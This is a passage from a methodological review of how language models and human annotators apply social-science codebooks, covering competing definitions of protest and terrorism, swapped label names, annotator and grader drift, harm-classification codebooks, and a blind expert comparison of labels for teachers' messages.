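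| Online protest | Probably excluded | Excluded | Not mentioned | Included |

The nurses' strike is a protest under CAMEO but not under the Consortium's current rule, which leaves out strikes for lack of resources. That exclusion is a practical decision about what to count and has little to do with what "protest" means. Halterman and Keith do not regard any of the four definitions as more accurate than the others, since each suits a different purpose.

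Halterman and Keith distinguish labels that are wrong because the codebook omits something important from labels that are wrong because the labeller misapplied a complete codebook. Annotators can agree perfectly and still make the first kind of error. To show this, Halterman and Keith simulated 10,000 news reports in which a peaceful protest raised some outcome, such as the opposition's share of the vote, by 1 and a violent event lowered it by 5. One codebook excluded violent events from "protest". The other did not mention violence, so experts who followed it labelled violent events as protests too. Under the simulation's equations, about a quarter of the events labelled as protests with the incomplete codebook are violent, which is enough to turn a true effect of +1 into an estimate of about −0.5. A more accurate model would not help, because it would only reproduce the experts' labels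 more closely.

### Removing definitions and changing names

In their earlier study, *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith tested whether models follow written rules at all. They used the Pakistan codebook, which has 12 categories of political violence; the Consortium's, which has eight types of event; and the Manifesto Project's, which has 142 categories for statements in party manifestos. The four models they tested had 7 to 12 billion parameters and are now well out of date.

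Three of the models passed the easiest checks on the Pakistan codebook. They returned only valid labels, and they could usually name the category when given its definition word for word. But all four changed some labels when the researchers listed the categories in a different order. Halterman and Keith then tested two of the models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, in three further ways:

- They added a note to a category saying that it did not apply if the text discussed an elephant, and added a remark about supporting elephants to the text. A model should reject the category only when both additions are present.
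- They replaced the category names with neutral ones such as LABEL_1.
- They kept the real names but attached them to the wrong definitions.

Both models did poorly on the elephant test, and they did worse with neutral or swapped category names than with the real ones. The elephant test is harsh, however, because a model had to be right on all four combinations of original and altered text and codebook, so an error unrelated to elephants also counted as a failure. Mistral's baseline accuracy on the Pakistani reports was only 49%.

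With the full Pakistan codebook, Mistral had an F1 score of 0.53, and removing parts of the codebook generally lowered it. But once the clarifications and examples had been removed, removing the definitions too raised the score. Halterman and Keith suggest that the model was not fully following the definitions. If it had ignored them completely, though, removing them should have made no difference. A one-sentence definition may mislead when the important exceptions are in the clarifications. For instance, the definition of a riot covers any crowd that becomes violent, and only the clarifications exclude most clashes with the police.

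Some of Mistral's mistakes were failures to follow the rules. It labelled one event a "rally", a word in the report's first sentence, although the event fitted the definition of a demonstration. It also classed a promise of more money for education as welfare, a category that the codebook says "excludes education". Further training on human-labelled examples raised its F1 on the Pakistani reports from 0.53 to 0.82. Such training can teach a model the annotators' unwritten habits as well as the written rules, so the higher score does not show that the model was making better use of the written definitions.

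### Swapped names in a codebook for political events

In a later study, *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to label what one political actor did to another. They used the PLOVER codebook, which has 15 main labels and rules that are hard to guess from the label names. The right label depends partly on whether an action has happened yet. An activist who announces a hunger strike against the security forces is labelled as threatening them, one who goes on hunger strike as protesting, and one who ends the strike after negotiations as yielding.

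Written rules helped a lot here. The models' average macro-F1, which gives every label equal weight, was 0.457 with label names alone, 0.574 with short definitions, and 0.633 when the prompt also contained examples and rules for difficult cases. But in a test on 312 examples, reversing the order of the entries in the fullest codebook changed 21.2% of the labels. Accuracy rose only from 0.619 to 0.625, so the change would not have been visible in an overall score.

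The researchers also repeated the tests with neutral names and with swapped names. With swapped names, the correct label for a protest was "mobilize", because that name now appeared above the definition of a protest.

| Content of the prompt | Accuracy, original names | Weighted F1, neutral names | Weighted F1, swapped names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short definitions | 0.612 | 0.566 | 0.105 |
| Full codebook | 0.619 | 0.519 | 0.081 |
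| Full codebook and step-by-step reasoning | 0.642 | 0.625 | 0.152 |
| Relevant parts of the full codebook | 0.633 | 0.522 | 0.191 |
| Examples without full definitions | 0.454 | 0.152 | 0.064 |

Weighted F1 gives common labels more weight and is only roughly comparable with accuracy. With neutral names, the models that had definitions still scored fairly well, so they could use a definition when the name was uninformative. With swapped names, every score was below 0.20. In one example, the label for threats in the swapped codebook was "aid", but the model still answered "threaten" for a text about North Korea threatening to shell a Christmas tree.

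The prompts with swapped names contradicted themselves, so their scores don't prove that names override definitions. He and colleagues changed the name at the top of each entry but left the original names in the general instructions and in some definitions. The instructions still told the model to label a protest that makes a demand as "PROTEST". The full codebook contained more of these leftover names than the short one and scored slightly lower, as one would expect if the leftover names confused the models. They might have confused people too, but the researchers did not test any people.

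### Competing definitions of the same concept

Researchers can avoid such contradictions by comparing real definitions that share a name. In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues collected 25 published definitions of six concepts. Three recent models, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and Claude Sonnet 5, labelled the same texts under each definition. The models labelled each text "include", "exclude" or, if it lacked a fact the definition required, "indeterminate".

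For two definitions *d* and *d′*, the disagreement rate is

δ(d, d′) = (1 / |U|) × Σ 1[y(u, d) ≠ y(u, d′)]

Here U is the set of texts that the model labelled under both definitions, and y(u, d) is its label for text u under definition d. The bracket equals 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they match, so δ is the share of texts whose label changed. Gemma's labels under the Consortium's 2021 and 2024 definitions of protest differed for 9.7% of texts, or about 315 of 3,249.

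The researchers averaged δ over all pairs of definitions of a concept and called the result definition sensitivity. A model might also change its labels because of wording alone, so as a control they paraphrased seven of the definitions twice without changing the rules and averaged δ over pairs of wordings.

| Concept | Gemma: new definition / paraphrase | Qwen: new definition / paraphrase | Sonnet: new definition / paraphrase |
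|---|---|---|---|
| Protest | 39.5% / 5.6% | 44.1% / 8.7% | 47.1% / 12.0% |
| Assassination | 53.7% / 11.7% | 40.3% / 15.2% | 48.6% / 12.1% |
| Terrorism | 41.1% / 13.8% | 22.1% / 10.9% | 38.8% / 13.9% |
| Hate speech | 3.4% / 1.6% | 5.0% / 2.2% | 2.9% / 1.4% |
| Climate contrarianism | 19.9% / 7.6% | 30.4% / 11.8% | 21.0% / 11.8% |
| Fake news | 17.2% / 9.7% | 14.3% / 4.9% | 61.0% / 22.2% |

Swapping definitions changed between 2.9% and 61.0% of labels on average, and paraphrasing changed between 1.4% and 22.2%. Swapping changed more labels than paraphrasing for every concept and model, so the labels depended on the rules as well as the wording.

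The models' labels for some texts changed with the definition they were given. In one news report, gunmen shot an army general outside his home and a militant group claimed responsibility. All three models labelled this terrorism under a definition by Leonard Weinberg and colleagues, which makes no distinction between soldiers and civilians. None did under Alex Schmid's definition, which says the main victims are generally civilians, and all three cited the general's military role. Another report described about a dozen people outside a high school who wanted a school board member to resign. The models counted them as protesters under ACLED's minimum of three people but not under the Mass Mobilization Protest Data's minimum of 50.

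The size of these effects depends heavily on the choice of texts. Mamaev and colleagues deliberately included disputed cases of protest and assassination, and used the assassination texts again for terrorism. They picked the hate speech texts at random, and no model labelled more than 3.3% of them hate speech under any definition. With so few positive labels, the results could differ little between definitions, so the low figures for hate speech do not show that the models failed to apply the definitions.

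The definition of protest affected the results more than the choice of model did. Gemma labeled 9.1% of the texts as protests under the definition in the Cross-National Time-Series Data Archive and 68.6% under the Consortium's 2021 definition. The order of the five definitions, from fewest protests to most, was the same for all three models.

News reports often omitted facts that a definition required, such as the size of a crowd. Under the Archive's definition, Gemma labelled 63.2% of the texts "indeterminate". Annotators who must answer yes or no need a convention for these cases. If they all assume, say, that an unreported crowd was large enough, they will agree, but a model given only the written definition has no access to that assumption.

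### Why the 61% figure for fake news misleads

Sonnet's 61.0% for fake news is the highest figure in the study, but it provides almost no evidence about how the definitions apply to individual claims. Some definitions depend on facts about the news outlet that published a claim, and the texts were single sentences without those facts. Sonnet labelled at most 0.8% of the texts fake news under any definition, and nearly all the disagreement was between "exclude" and "indeterminate".

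The model received the 600 claims in 12 batches of 50 and tended to give a whole batch the same label. Under Allcott and Gentzkow's definition it labelled nearly everything "exclude". Under Gelfert's, and under Zhou and Zafarani's, it labelled nearly everything "indeterminate". Under the definition by Lazer and colleagues, four batches were "indeterminate" and eight were "exclude". These patterns are enough to reproduce the average:

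| Definitions compared | Approximate share of labels that differ |
|---|---|
| Allcott and Gentzkow; Gelfert | 100% |
| Allcott and Gentzkow; Zhou and Zafarani | 100% |
| Gelfert; Zhou and Zafarani | 0% |
| Allcott and Gentzkow; Lazer and colleagues | 33% |
| Gelfert; Lazer and colleagues | 67% |
| Zhou and Zafarani; Lazer and colleagues | 67% |
| Average | 61% |

The 22.2% for paraphrases comes from the same four batches. Sonnet labelled every claim "exclude" under both paraphrases of the Lazer definition, so the two paraphrases produced identical labels and each differed from the original on a third of the claims. When the researchers reran one of the batches with the original prompt, all 50 labels changed to "exclude". The sample is therefore closer to 12 observations than to 600. Without this result, the largest effect of swapping definitions is Gemma's 53.7% for assassination.

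### A definition that its owners revised

A revised definition can also conflict with the earlier one. The Consortium's 2021 definition of protest covered strikes and the pickets of striking workers, but its 2024 definition does not. All three models labelled the nurses' picket a protest under the 2021 definition but excluded it under the 2024 one, citing the new exception for workers' pickets.

| Model | Labelled protest, 2021 definition | Labelled protest, 2024 definition | Change in percentage points (95% interval) | Texts with the same label under both |
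|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.6% | 61.3% | −7.3 (−8.5 to −6.1) | 90.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 66.1% | 57.6% | −8.5 (−9.7 to −7.3) | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.0% | 70.3% | −1.7 (−3.4 to −0.1) | 79.7% |

Almost all the changes between "include" and "exclude" were in the expected direction. Gemma moved 264 texts from "include" to "exclude" and 10 the other way.

The share of texts Sonnet labelled as protests fell by only 1.7 points, although it moved 309 texts from "include" to "exclude" and only 14 back. Those moves alone would have lowered the share by about nine points, so about 240 more texts must have moved from "indeterminate" to "include" than in the opposite direction. Some of these changes may be random variation, since Sonnet changed 5.0% of its protest labels when the researchers ran the same prompts again.

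A revision like this, known as definitional drift, can make a correct model look wrong. Annotators who used the 2021 rule could all agree that the nurses were protesting. If researchers then gave a model the 2024 rule and scored it against those labels, its correct answer would count as an error. Using each rule for the years when it was in force would instead make protests seem to become rarer in 2024, even if the events themselves had not changed. The drop would probably be smaller than in this study if the news contained fewer disputed cases. To avoid both problems, researchers need to record which version of the rule produced each label and relabel the old texts before comparing years.

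### Responding to a rule and following it

The experiments with swapped names suggest that models neglect definitions, while those with competing definitions show that definitions change many labels. Both can be true because the disagreement rate measures whether a label changes, not whether the new label is correct. Mamaev and colleagues had no correct labels for comparison.

The two kinds of test also differ in how far they move a word from its ordinary meaning. Competing definitions of protest all fit the ordinary word reasonably well, so a model can start with what it learned in training and adjust it, for example by leaving out strikes. When category names are swapped, the model must use a word to mean something quite different. The swapped-name tests also used models with at most 9 billion parameters, whereas the two models of known size in the later study were newer and had 27 and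 31 billion.

Even the newer models did not follow the rules consistently. A stricter version of the Global Terrorism Database's definition of assassination counts only successful attacks, so any text that meets it must also meet the original. But under the original definition, each model excluded between 4.5% and 9.6% of the texts it had included under the stricter one. Misunderstanding the rules probably doesn't explain this, because each model correctly answered at least 48 of 50 questions about the protest and assassination definitions. Some of the contradictions are probably noise, since paraphrasing alone changed more than a tenth of the assassination labels.

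The models also applied the same rule differently. Under ACLED's definition, Qwen found protests in 22.4% of the texts and Sonnet in 54.4%. Either at least one model misapplied the definition, or the definition leaves many cases open.

The most likely explanation is that models adjust their learned idea of a category when a rule gives a clear instruction, such as a minimum of 50 people, but do so less reliably when the rule requires judgement. Researchers could test this with texts whose correct label follows directly from the codebook. They should also repeat the swapped-name test on current models after removing every leftover name from the prompt.

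### When the written rule is unclear

Sometimes a model has no clear rule to follow. In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, Tai and Li (2026) gave the Pakistan codebook to Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model than those in *Codebook LLMs*. Llama correctly labelled only 42% of the reports that annotators had put in the category "other" and called another 30% assassinations. The codebook defines an assassination as an attempt to kill a specific individual, but a clarification also applies the label when someone finds a body with bullet wounds or signs of torture. A model that follows the clarification will label an unexplained killing an assassination even if nothing suggests that the killer chose that victim.

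Tai and Li rewrote the clarification to require evidence of targeting and gave clearer conditions for "other". On new reports, Llama's F1 for "other" rose from 0.429 to 0.535, and Gemma 4 31B also improved. The category name doesn't seem to have caused the original problem, because replacing it with a neutral name made Llama do worse on "other". The higher scores mean that the models matched the old labels better, but they don't make the new rule a better definition of assassination.

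In other cases the human labels were inconsistent. Several reports used nearly the same words to describe security forces destroying the houses or hideouts of suspected militants. Annotators had labelled some of these as attacks on civilians and others as attacks on combatants, so no consistent reading of the rules could match all the labels.

A second codebook sorts politicians' statements about European summits into claiming credit, sharing credit, shifting blame and plain description. The original annotators reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training and revision, while independent annotators who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. Tai and Li suggest that the original team may have relied on training and shared conventions that the codebook doesn't include. A model given only the published codebook would also lack that training and those conventions.

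## Annotators who depart from a long rulebook

Researchers can try to close such gaps by writing down every exception, but the codebook may then become too long for annotators to follow. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) gave human annotators and models the same detailed codebooks, one of them more than 300 lines long. The models agreed with one another more often than the annotators did. Berlin and Swanda found that where the two groups differed, the annotators had often replaced the written rule with a simpler one of their own.

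### How the study compared people and models

Berlin and Swanda work at Cisco AI Defense, which builds systems that detect harmful conversations with chatbots. They wrote a codebook for each type of harm, with a definition, required elements, worked examples and rulings on borderline cases. A conversation counts as harassment, for instance, only if it has a real target, hostile personal intent, and targeting behaviour such as threats or a sustained campaign. If any of these is in doubt, the label does not apply.

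Four human annotators and three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1) labelled the same 392 conversations from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests for testing chatbots. Berlin and Swanda took three of the four annotators and counted how often each trio disagreed on whether the user was trying to cause or obtain harm.

| Category | Annotators not unanimous, per 1,000 | Models not unanimous, per 1,000 | Approximate number of conversations, annotators / models |
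|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 | 17 / 15 |
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 | 118 / 33 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 | 9 / 5 |

The models' advantage is large only for non-violent crime, a category that includes copyright infringement, drug manufacture and hacking. For the other two categories, it amounts to a handful of conversations.

For non-violent crime, the annotators' labels were closer to GPT-5.4's labels under the full codebook than to its labels under any of five shorter definitions, so the annotators had not simply ignored the codebook.

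### Two habits

The annotators' majority and the models' majority disagreed about the user's intent in 91 cases. Berlin and Swanda examined every case and found two habits among the annotators.

One departure was to put a conversation in a single category when several applied. A request for an anonymous note insulting a Jewish classmate with racial slurs meets all three conditions for harassment, but two of the four annotators did not label it harassment. Berlin and Swanda think those two had probably labeled it hate speech and not gone on to consider other categories.

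The other habit was to react to alarming wording without applying the rule. Two annotators labelled a request for a convincing bomb threat as harassment, although it named no target. GPT-5.4 Nano, a small model, did much the same on a separate set of real conversations. In 93% of its disagreements with Opus, Nano applied the label and Opus did not, often because Nano matched a harmful keyword and ignored the exclusions that followed.

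Habits like these can produce perfect agreement on labels that contradict the codebook. Suppose 20 out of 100 messages meet the rule for harassment, and ten of those are also hate speech. If every annotator labels those ten only as hate speech, they all mark just the other ten as harassment, and their kappa for harassment is 1. A model that follows the codebook marks all 20. It matches the annotators on 90 messages, and chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.74, so its kappa with them is 0.16 / 0.26, or about 0.62, even though it is the only labeller that followed the rule.

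Three of the four annotators did not label a request to download a copyrighted film for free as a non-violent crime, although the codebook lists piracy as one. Berlin and Swanda suspect that these annotators did not think of piracy as a real crime. The majority label therefore contradicts the codebook, and if the study had employed only those three, they would have agreed unanimously on the wrong answer.

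Berlin and Swanda mention 100 similar cases, but they found only 91 in which the human and model majorities disagreed. If the models followed the rule, most annotators can't have departed from it in all 100. Berlin and Swanda do not report how many of the 91 disagreements each habit explains, or in how many the annotators were unanimous.

### Reasons to doubt the comparison

The study concludes that models should produce the labels while people write the rules, which suits a company that sells automated moderation. Berlin and Swanda also wrote the codebooks used to decide who was right, and have not published them because of the harmful examples they contain. Outsiders therefore cannot check most of the 91 verdicts. The film request is a clearer case because the rule names piracy.

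The task was also easier for the models, which received one codebook and one conversation at a time, while the annotators had to keep many categories in mind. This may be why the annotators tended to choose a single category, and asking people about one category at a time, as the Icelandic study did, might remove much of that tendency. Berlin and Swanda acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the models applied the rules more consistently or just had the whole document in front of them.

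Agreement can also be high because a rule rarely applies. On the real conversations, replacing a one-paragraph definition of harassment with the full codebook cut disagreement between Opus and GPT-5.4 Mini from 22.9 to 0.4 per 1,000. But under the codebook, labellers are to say no when in doubt, and some categories had very few positive conversations in the sample, as few as 16 for harassment. The study reports no chance-corrected coefficient.

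Three models that agree may not amount to three independent opinions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models judge how pairs of sentences were logically related and compared their answers with the majority of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is roughly

n = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, n is about 2.2. Three models with the same correlation would be worth about 1.7 votes. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and on 29 of those the answer differed from the human majority.

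Models might share errors because they learned from similar data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models were both wrong on one set of tests, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, and that more accurate models had more closely correlated errors. But some of these shared "errors" may be differences of meaning. When all nine of Kohli's models departed from the human majority, about half of the confusions came from labelling too many pairs as contradictions, possibly because the models apply "contradiction" more broadly than people do.

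### Annotators who relax after training

Psychologists knew of a similar problem with human observers by the early 1970s. Taplin and Reid (1973), in *Effects of Instructional Set and Experimenter Influence On Observer Reliability*, trained 18 students to record the behaviour of mothers and children on video. Training ended when a student's records matched a reference version at least 70% of the time on two consecutive days. As soon as the students began what they believed was the real data collection, agreement with the reference fell by 16% on average, then stayed roughly level.

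Students who knew that certain sessions would be checked did better in those sessions and worse in the ones around them. This suggests that they had become less careful, since students who had forgotten the rules could not have remembered them for just a day. If annotators know that a pilot is a test, a high kappa from it may therefore overstate how closely they follow the codebook afterwards. Agreement was also lower when the behaviour was more complex.

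Habits can also build up over a long task. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three annotators gave longer and longer runs of the same label as they worked through batches of tweets. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds to under nine. They spent about as long on the tweets they disagreed about as on the others, so haste alone does not explain their disagreements.

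### Graders who change their standard

Taplin and Reid's students drifted from a fixed standard, but people can also change the standard itself as they read more texts. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They watched nine software practitioners grade a model's output as good or bad. In the default task, the model had extracted the names of entities, such as companies, from tweets.

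Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them had a rule that the extracted entities should be proper nouns. At first they rejected any output containing an entity that wasn't one, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to accept those in which most of the entities were. They could have kept the rule's wording the same throughout, but a model that applied it to every entity would have matched their early grades and disagreed with the later ones.

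To stay consistent with earlier grades, one of these graders twice marked an output as bad without believing it was. This made the grades more reliable but less valid, since they no longer recorded what the grader thought.

A study of nine people in sessions of about an hour can't show how common criteria drift is. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found that people added criteria after seeing a model's outputs, but it raises the question of whether their standards had changed or they were reacting to quirks of those outputs. A grader who adds a rule about formatting after three badly formatted answers may have cared about formatting all along.

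The largest measurement comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for one, a tie, or "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an overall average of 17.1%.

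New voters do not explain the whole rise. When the same voter judged the same pair more than a month apart, the increase was 2.30 points a month, although this estimate comes from far fewer votes. Harder questions could also have made the answers worse. Controlling for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts barely changed the result, but the data do not include the prompts, so Chen and colleagues could not compare votes on identical prompts.

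In 2024, voters who chose a winner picked the stronger model as often at the end of the period as at the start, even though their idea of an acceptable answer had changed. If all annotators become stricter together, kappa will not show it, and a model that matches the 2023 labels will seem too lenient when compared with the 2024 labels.

A person may give a different answer the second time without having changed standards. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 scientists rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The average rating rose by 0.44 on a ten-point scale, with an interval from −0.12 to 1.01, so there may have been no overall shift. Individual scientists were so inconsistent that a change of less than about 4.4 points in one scientist's rating could be noise. These results are better evidence of inconsistency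 than of a common change in standards, although Zhang and colleagues describe the ratings as drifting.

Researchers can check for drift by hiding repeated items among new ones. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical pattern in research papers, two annotators relabelled 80 items each. One kept 61 labels and the other 67, and few of the changes involved the label "annoying". Yet the second annotator's share of "annoying" labels for 2026 papers rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second. Eighty repeats are too few to reliably measure a shift in such a rare label.

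### When the written rule should give way

If annotators all depart from a rule in the same way, the rule may be at fault. The first version of Cisco's harassment codebook excluded political criticism of public figures. When tested on HarmBench, it missed 26 cases of harassment, about 65% of the total. Seventeen were requests to invent defamatory material about named politicians, and six were requests with generic targets, such as one to bully a child. All four annotators had labelled 23 of the 26 as harassment.

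The annotators had a good case. Inventing a scandal about a politician is different from criticising one, so an exclusion meant to protect criticism should not have covered it. Berlin and Swanda revised the codebook in several steps, and the share of missed cases fell to 48%. They drew the revisions from other conversations on which models disagreed, not from the annotators' unanimous judgments, although those judgments pointed to the same weakness.

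Elsewhere in the paper, Berlin and Swanda say annotators are mistaken when they flag political criticism of public figures. Both judgements can be right if one concerns criticism and the other fabrication. But criticism and fabrication are easy to confuse, and some of the 91 supposed annotator errors may be further signs of an overly narrow rule.

If annotators all depart from a rule, that is a reason to review it, but whether to change it depends on what the label is for. A company that must stop its chatbot from helping people infringe copyright should keep piracy in its codebook, even if its annotators consider piracy harmless. But if the label is supposed to record what the public regards as criminal, the annotators' view is evidence that the rule is wrong.

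Before changing anything, researchers should show the annotators the relevant passage and ask them to label the text again, without revealing the model's answer. Annotators who had forgotten the passage will probably change their labels. If they understand the passage and still reject the label it calls for, researchers should consider their reasons. Annotators may also be following feedback they received in training. *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (2025) points out that a model would need this feedback in writing.

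A later judgement can also be better informed. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), eight people rated a chatbot's answers again after an average of 44 hours. Some revised their ratings because they had since tried what the chatbot suggested, such as a recipe.

When annotators follow the codebook, a bad rule can go unnoticed. One request asked for an article claiming that the death toll of the Armenian genocide was grossly inflated. Only one of the four annotators labeled it hate speech. That annotator had found what Berlin and Swanda acknowledge is a gap in the codebook, which had no rule on genocide denial.

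## Teachers' messages: a blind expert compares people and models

Berlin and Swanda used their own rules to judge the disagreements between annotators and models. A more neutral test is to show both sets of labels to an outside expert without revealing where they came from. Education researchers at the University of Washington did this with messages that teachers and other school staff had sent to an AI assistant. The annotators agreed with one another much more than with the models, but the expert preferred the models' labels almost as often as the annotators'.

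### Three annotators, five models and 72 codes

Teachers use the assistant for tasks such as planning lessons, writing tests and drafting letters to parents. *Human-LLM Collaborative Inductive Coding for Conceptualizing K-12 Educator AI Use* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes how a codebook for these messages was built. Claude models proposed labels for thousands of short exchanges, and the researchers decided which labels to keep, merge or discard. The final codebook has 72 labels, called codes, and one message can receive several.

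Three annotators with backgrounds in education then labelled 2,560 messages. All three labelled the same 289 messages in three rounds of calibration, in which they discussed their disagreements and worked out a shared protocol. The other 2,271 messages each had a single annotator.

In a companion study, the same team had five models apply the codebook to these messages. The team measured agreement with Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of codes two labellers share by the number that at least one of them used:

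J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose a teacher asks for three weeks of lessons on persuasive writing. One annotator assigns "unit planning" and "English language arts skills", and another assigns "unit planning" and "learning standards alignment". They share one of the three codes they used between them, so the similarity is 1/3. If the second annotator had assigned only "unit planning", it would be 1/2. The similarity ranges from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets.

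Jaccard similarity ignores codes that neither labeller used. Each message gets about two of the 72 codes, so two labellers who disagree completely about a message still both leave out nearly all the codes. Counting those matches would make everyone look reliable. Unlike kappa and alpha, Jaccard similarity does not correct for chance.

Average similarity was 0.52 between annotators and 0.30 between annotators and models. These figures come from different messages, so the gap is weaker evidence than it would usually be that the models did much worse than an additional annotator would have done. The 0.52 comes from the calibration messages, which the annotators labelled while they were meeting to settle their differences. The 0.30 covers 2,210 messages, most of which one annotator labelled alone. Taplin and Reid's observers agreed less with the reference records as soon as their training ended,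 and the annotators' agreement may also have dropped after calibration. On the other hand, agreement rose from one calibration round to the next, so 0.52 may understate how well the annotators agreed by the end. Scoring the models on the calibration messages alone would give a fairer comparison.

### What the expert preferred

*Decoding Instructional Dialogue* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of teachers' conversations with AI, tested models by comparing their labels with those of human annotators. In the later blind comparison, an expert judged human and model labels in the same way. The expert had a doctorate in education and school teaching experience, and had taken no part in the labelling. For each message, the expert saw two sets of codes in random order and could prefer either one, call both adequate or call neither adequate.

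There were 855 such pairs. In 555 of them an annotator's codes appeared beside a model's, in 210 both sets came from models, and in 85 both came from annotators. The other five covered rare codes. The expert preferred one set in 801 of the 855 pairs.

The expert expressed a preference in 515 of the 555 pairs that compared an annotator's set with a model's, choosing the annotator's in 265 (51.5%) and the model's in 250 (48.5%). The 95% interval for the annotators' share is 47.0% to 55.9%.

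An expert choosing at random would also have ended up near 50%, so this result alone does not show that the two sources were equally good. The results for individual models are more informative.

| Model | Similarity to annotators | Pairs with a preference | Expert preferred the model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.32 | 102 | 58.8% | 48.6% to 68.5% |
| Gemini Flash | 0.34 | 102 | 57.8% | 47.7% to 67.6% |
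| GPT-5.5 | 0.33 | 106 | 49.1% | 39.2% to 59.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.23 | 103 | 39.8% | 30.3% to 49.9% |
| Claude Haiku | 0.28 | 102 | 37.3% | 27.9% to 47.4% |

If the expert had liked all five models equally, differences this large would arise by chance only about three times in 1,000, so the expert was responding to something in the labels. For GPT-4o, the oldest of the five, the expert may have been responding partly to missing codes. GPT-4o left 40.7% of messages without any code, compared with 2.2% for the annotators.

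The even split overall depends on which models are included. When GPT-4o and Claude Haiku are excluded, the expert preferred the model in 171 of 310 cases, or 55%. The interval runs from just under 50% to 61%, so even the remaining three models were not clearly better than the annotators.

The team concludes that agreement with annotators is an inadequate measure of quality. The three models most similar to the annotators were also the three that the expert liked best, but the measure was misleading for comparing models with people. These models had a similarity of about 0.33, against 0.52 among annotators, which suggested that they were much worse than a person, but the expert found them no worse.

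To rank all eight labellers, the team used the Bradley-Terry model, which turns wins and losses in pairs into one score per competitor. If labeller *i* has the score bᵢ, the probability that the expert prefers it to labeller *j* is

P(i over j) = e^(bᵢ) / (e^(bᵢ) + e^(bⱼ))

The scores are the ones that best fit the 801 preferences. Claude Opus came first with 0.351, and one of the annotators came second with 0.288. These scores are so close that the formula predicts the expert would choose Opus over this annotator only about 52% of the time. GPT-5.5 and Gemini Flash came above the other two annotators, Claude Haiku came below all three annotators, and GPT-4o came last with −0.524. Opus has a predicted 71% chance of winning against GPT-4o.

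The team reports that the gap between the best and worst models was 14 times the gap between the best model and the best annotator. That ratio means little because the smaller gap could easily be zero. But the choice of model still matters, because a weak model would produce worse labels than a research team's annotators could, and a strong one probably would not.

### Codes that the annotators may have under-applied

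The team then looked for individual codes on which the expert favoured one source. For each code, it counted how often the expert preferred the set that contained the code when the other set did not.

| Code | Preferred when only the model used it | Preferred when only the annotator used it |
|---|---|---|
| English language arts skills | 61% | 30% |
| Entire lesson planning | 56% | 32% |
| Unit planning | 79% | 0 of 3 cases |
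| Tiered scaffolding | 27% | 86% |
| Summative assessments | 21% | 75% |
| Multimedia use for instruction | 35% | 71% |

For the first three codes, the annotators agreed with each other moderately well. Similarity was 0.48 for English language arts skills (reading and writing), 0.50 for planning a whole lesson, and 0.56 for planning a unit (a series of lessons on one topic). Yet the expert approved of these codes more often when a model had used them than when an annotator had. The team's explanation is that the annotators all read the codes narrowly and left them off messages where they applied.

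People can agree well in this way because messages they all overlook do not lower their agreement. Suppose 30 messages ask for help with planning a unit, but two annotators use the code only when the request is very explicit. Each marks 14 messages, ten of which they both mark, so together they mark 18. Their similarity for this code is 10/18, or 0.56, the same as the study's figure for unit planning. The 12 messages they both missed are not counted. A model that marks all 30 shares 14 with each annotator, so its similarity to each is 14/30, or 0.47. This is lower than the annotators' similarity to each other, even though the model found every case and each annotator missed more than half.

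This explanation accounts for only part of the results. Annotators who keep a code for the clearest cases should seldom be wrong when they use it. But when only the annotator had used the code for English language arts or for whole lessons, the expert preferred the set without it about 70% of the time. For these two codes, the annotators and the models may have disagreed about which messages qualified, not just how many. Unit planning fits the explanation better. If the annotators read that code narrowly, they should seldom have used it when a model did not, and the expert saw only three such messages.

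The percentages also have a problem, because the expert compared whole sets of codes rather than individual codes. A set that contained "unit planning" may have won because of another code in it.

There are also few cases, with a median of 18 contested pairs per code. Suppose only the model used the code in nine of those pairs and only the annotator used it in the other nine. If the source made no difference and each set had an even chance of winning, the two percentages would still differ by 30 points or more about a quarter of the time. The gaps for English language arts and whole lessons are 31 and 24 points, and among dozens of codes, some gaps of this size would appear by chance. For unit planning, losing three cases out of three is compatible with a true approval rate as high as 71%.

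The annotators' agreement with each other was not especially strong either. When two annotators use a rare code equally often, a Jaccard similarity of *J* corresponds to a kappa of about 2*J* / (1 + *J*). The three codes therefore have kappas of roughly 0.65 to 0.72, around the conventional minimum for tentative conclusions. On the code for whole lessons, the models were also not far from the annotators. The team lists that code among those with a similarity above 0.40 between people and models, compared with 0.50 among the annotators. The team puts unit planning in the same group in one place and in a lower group in another.

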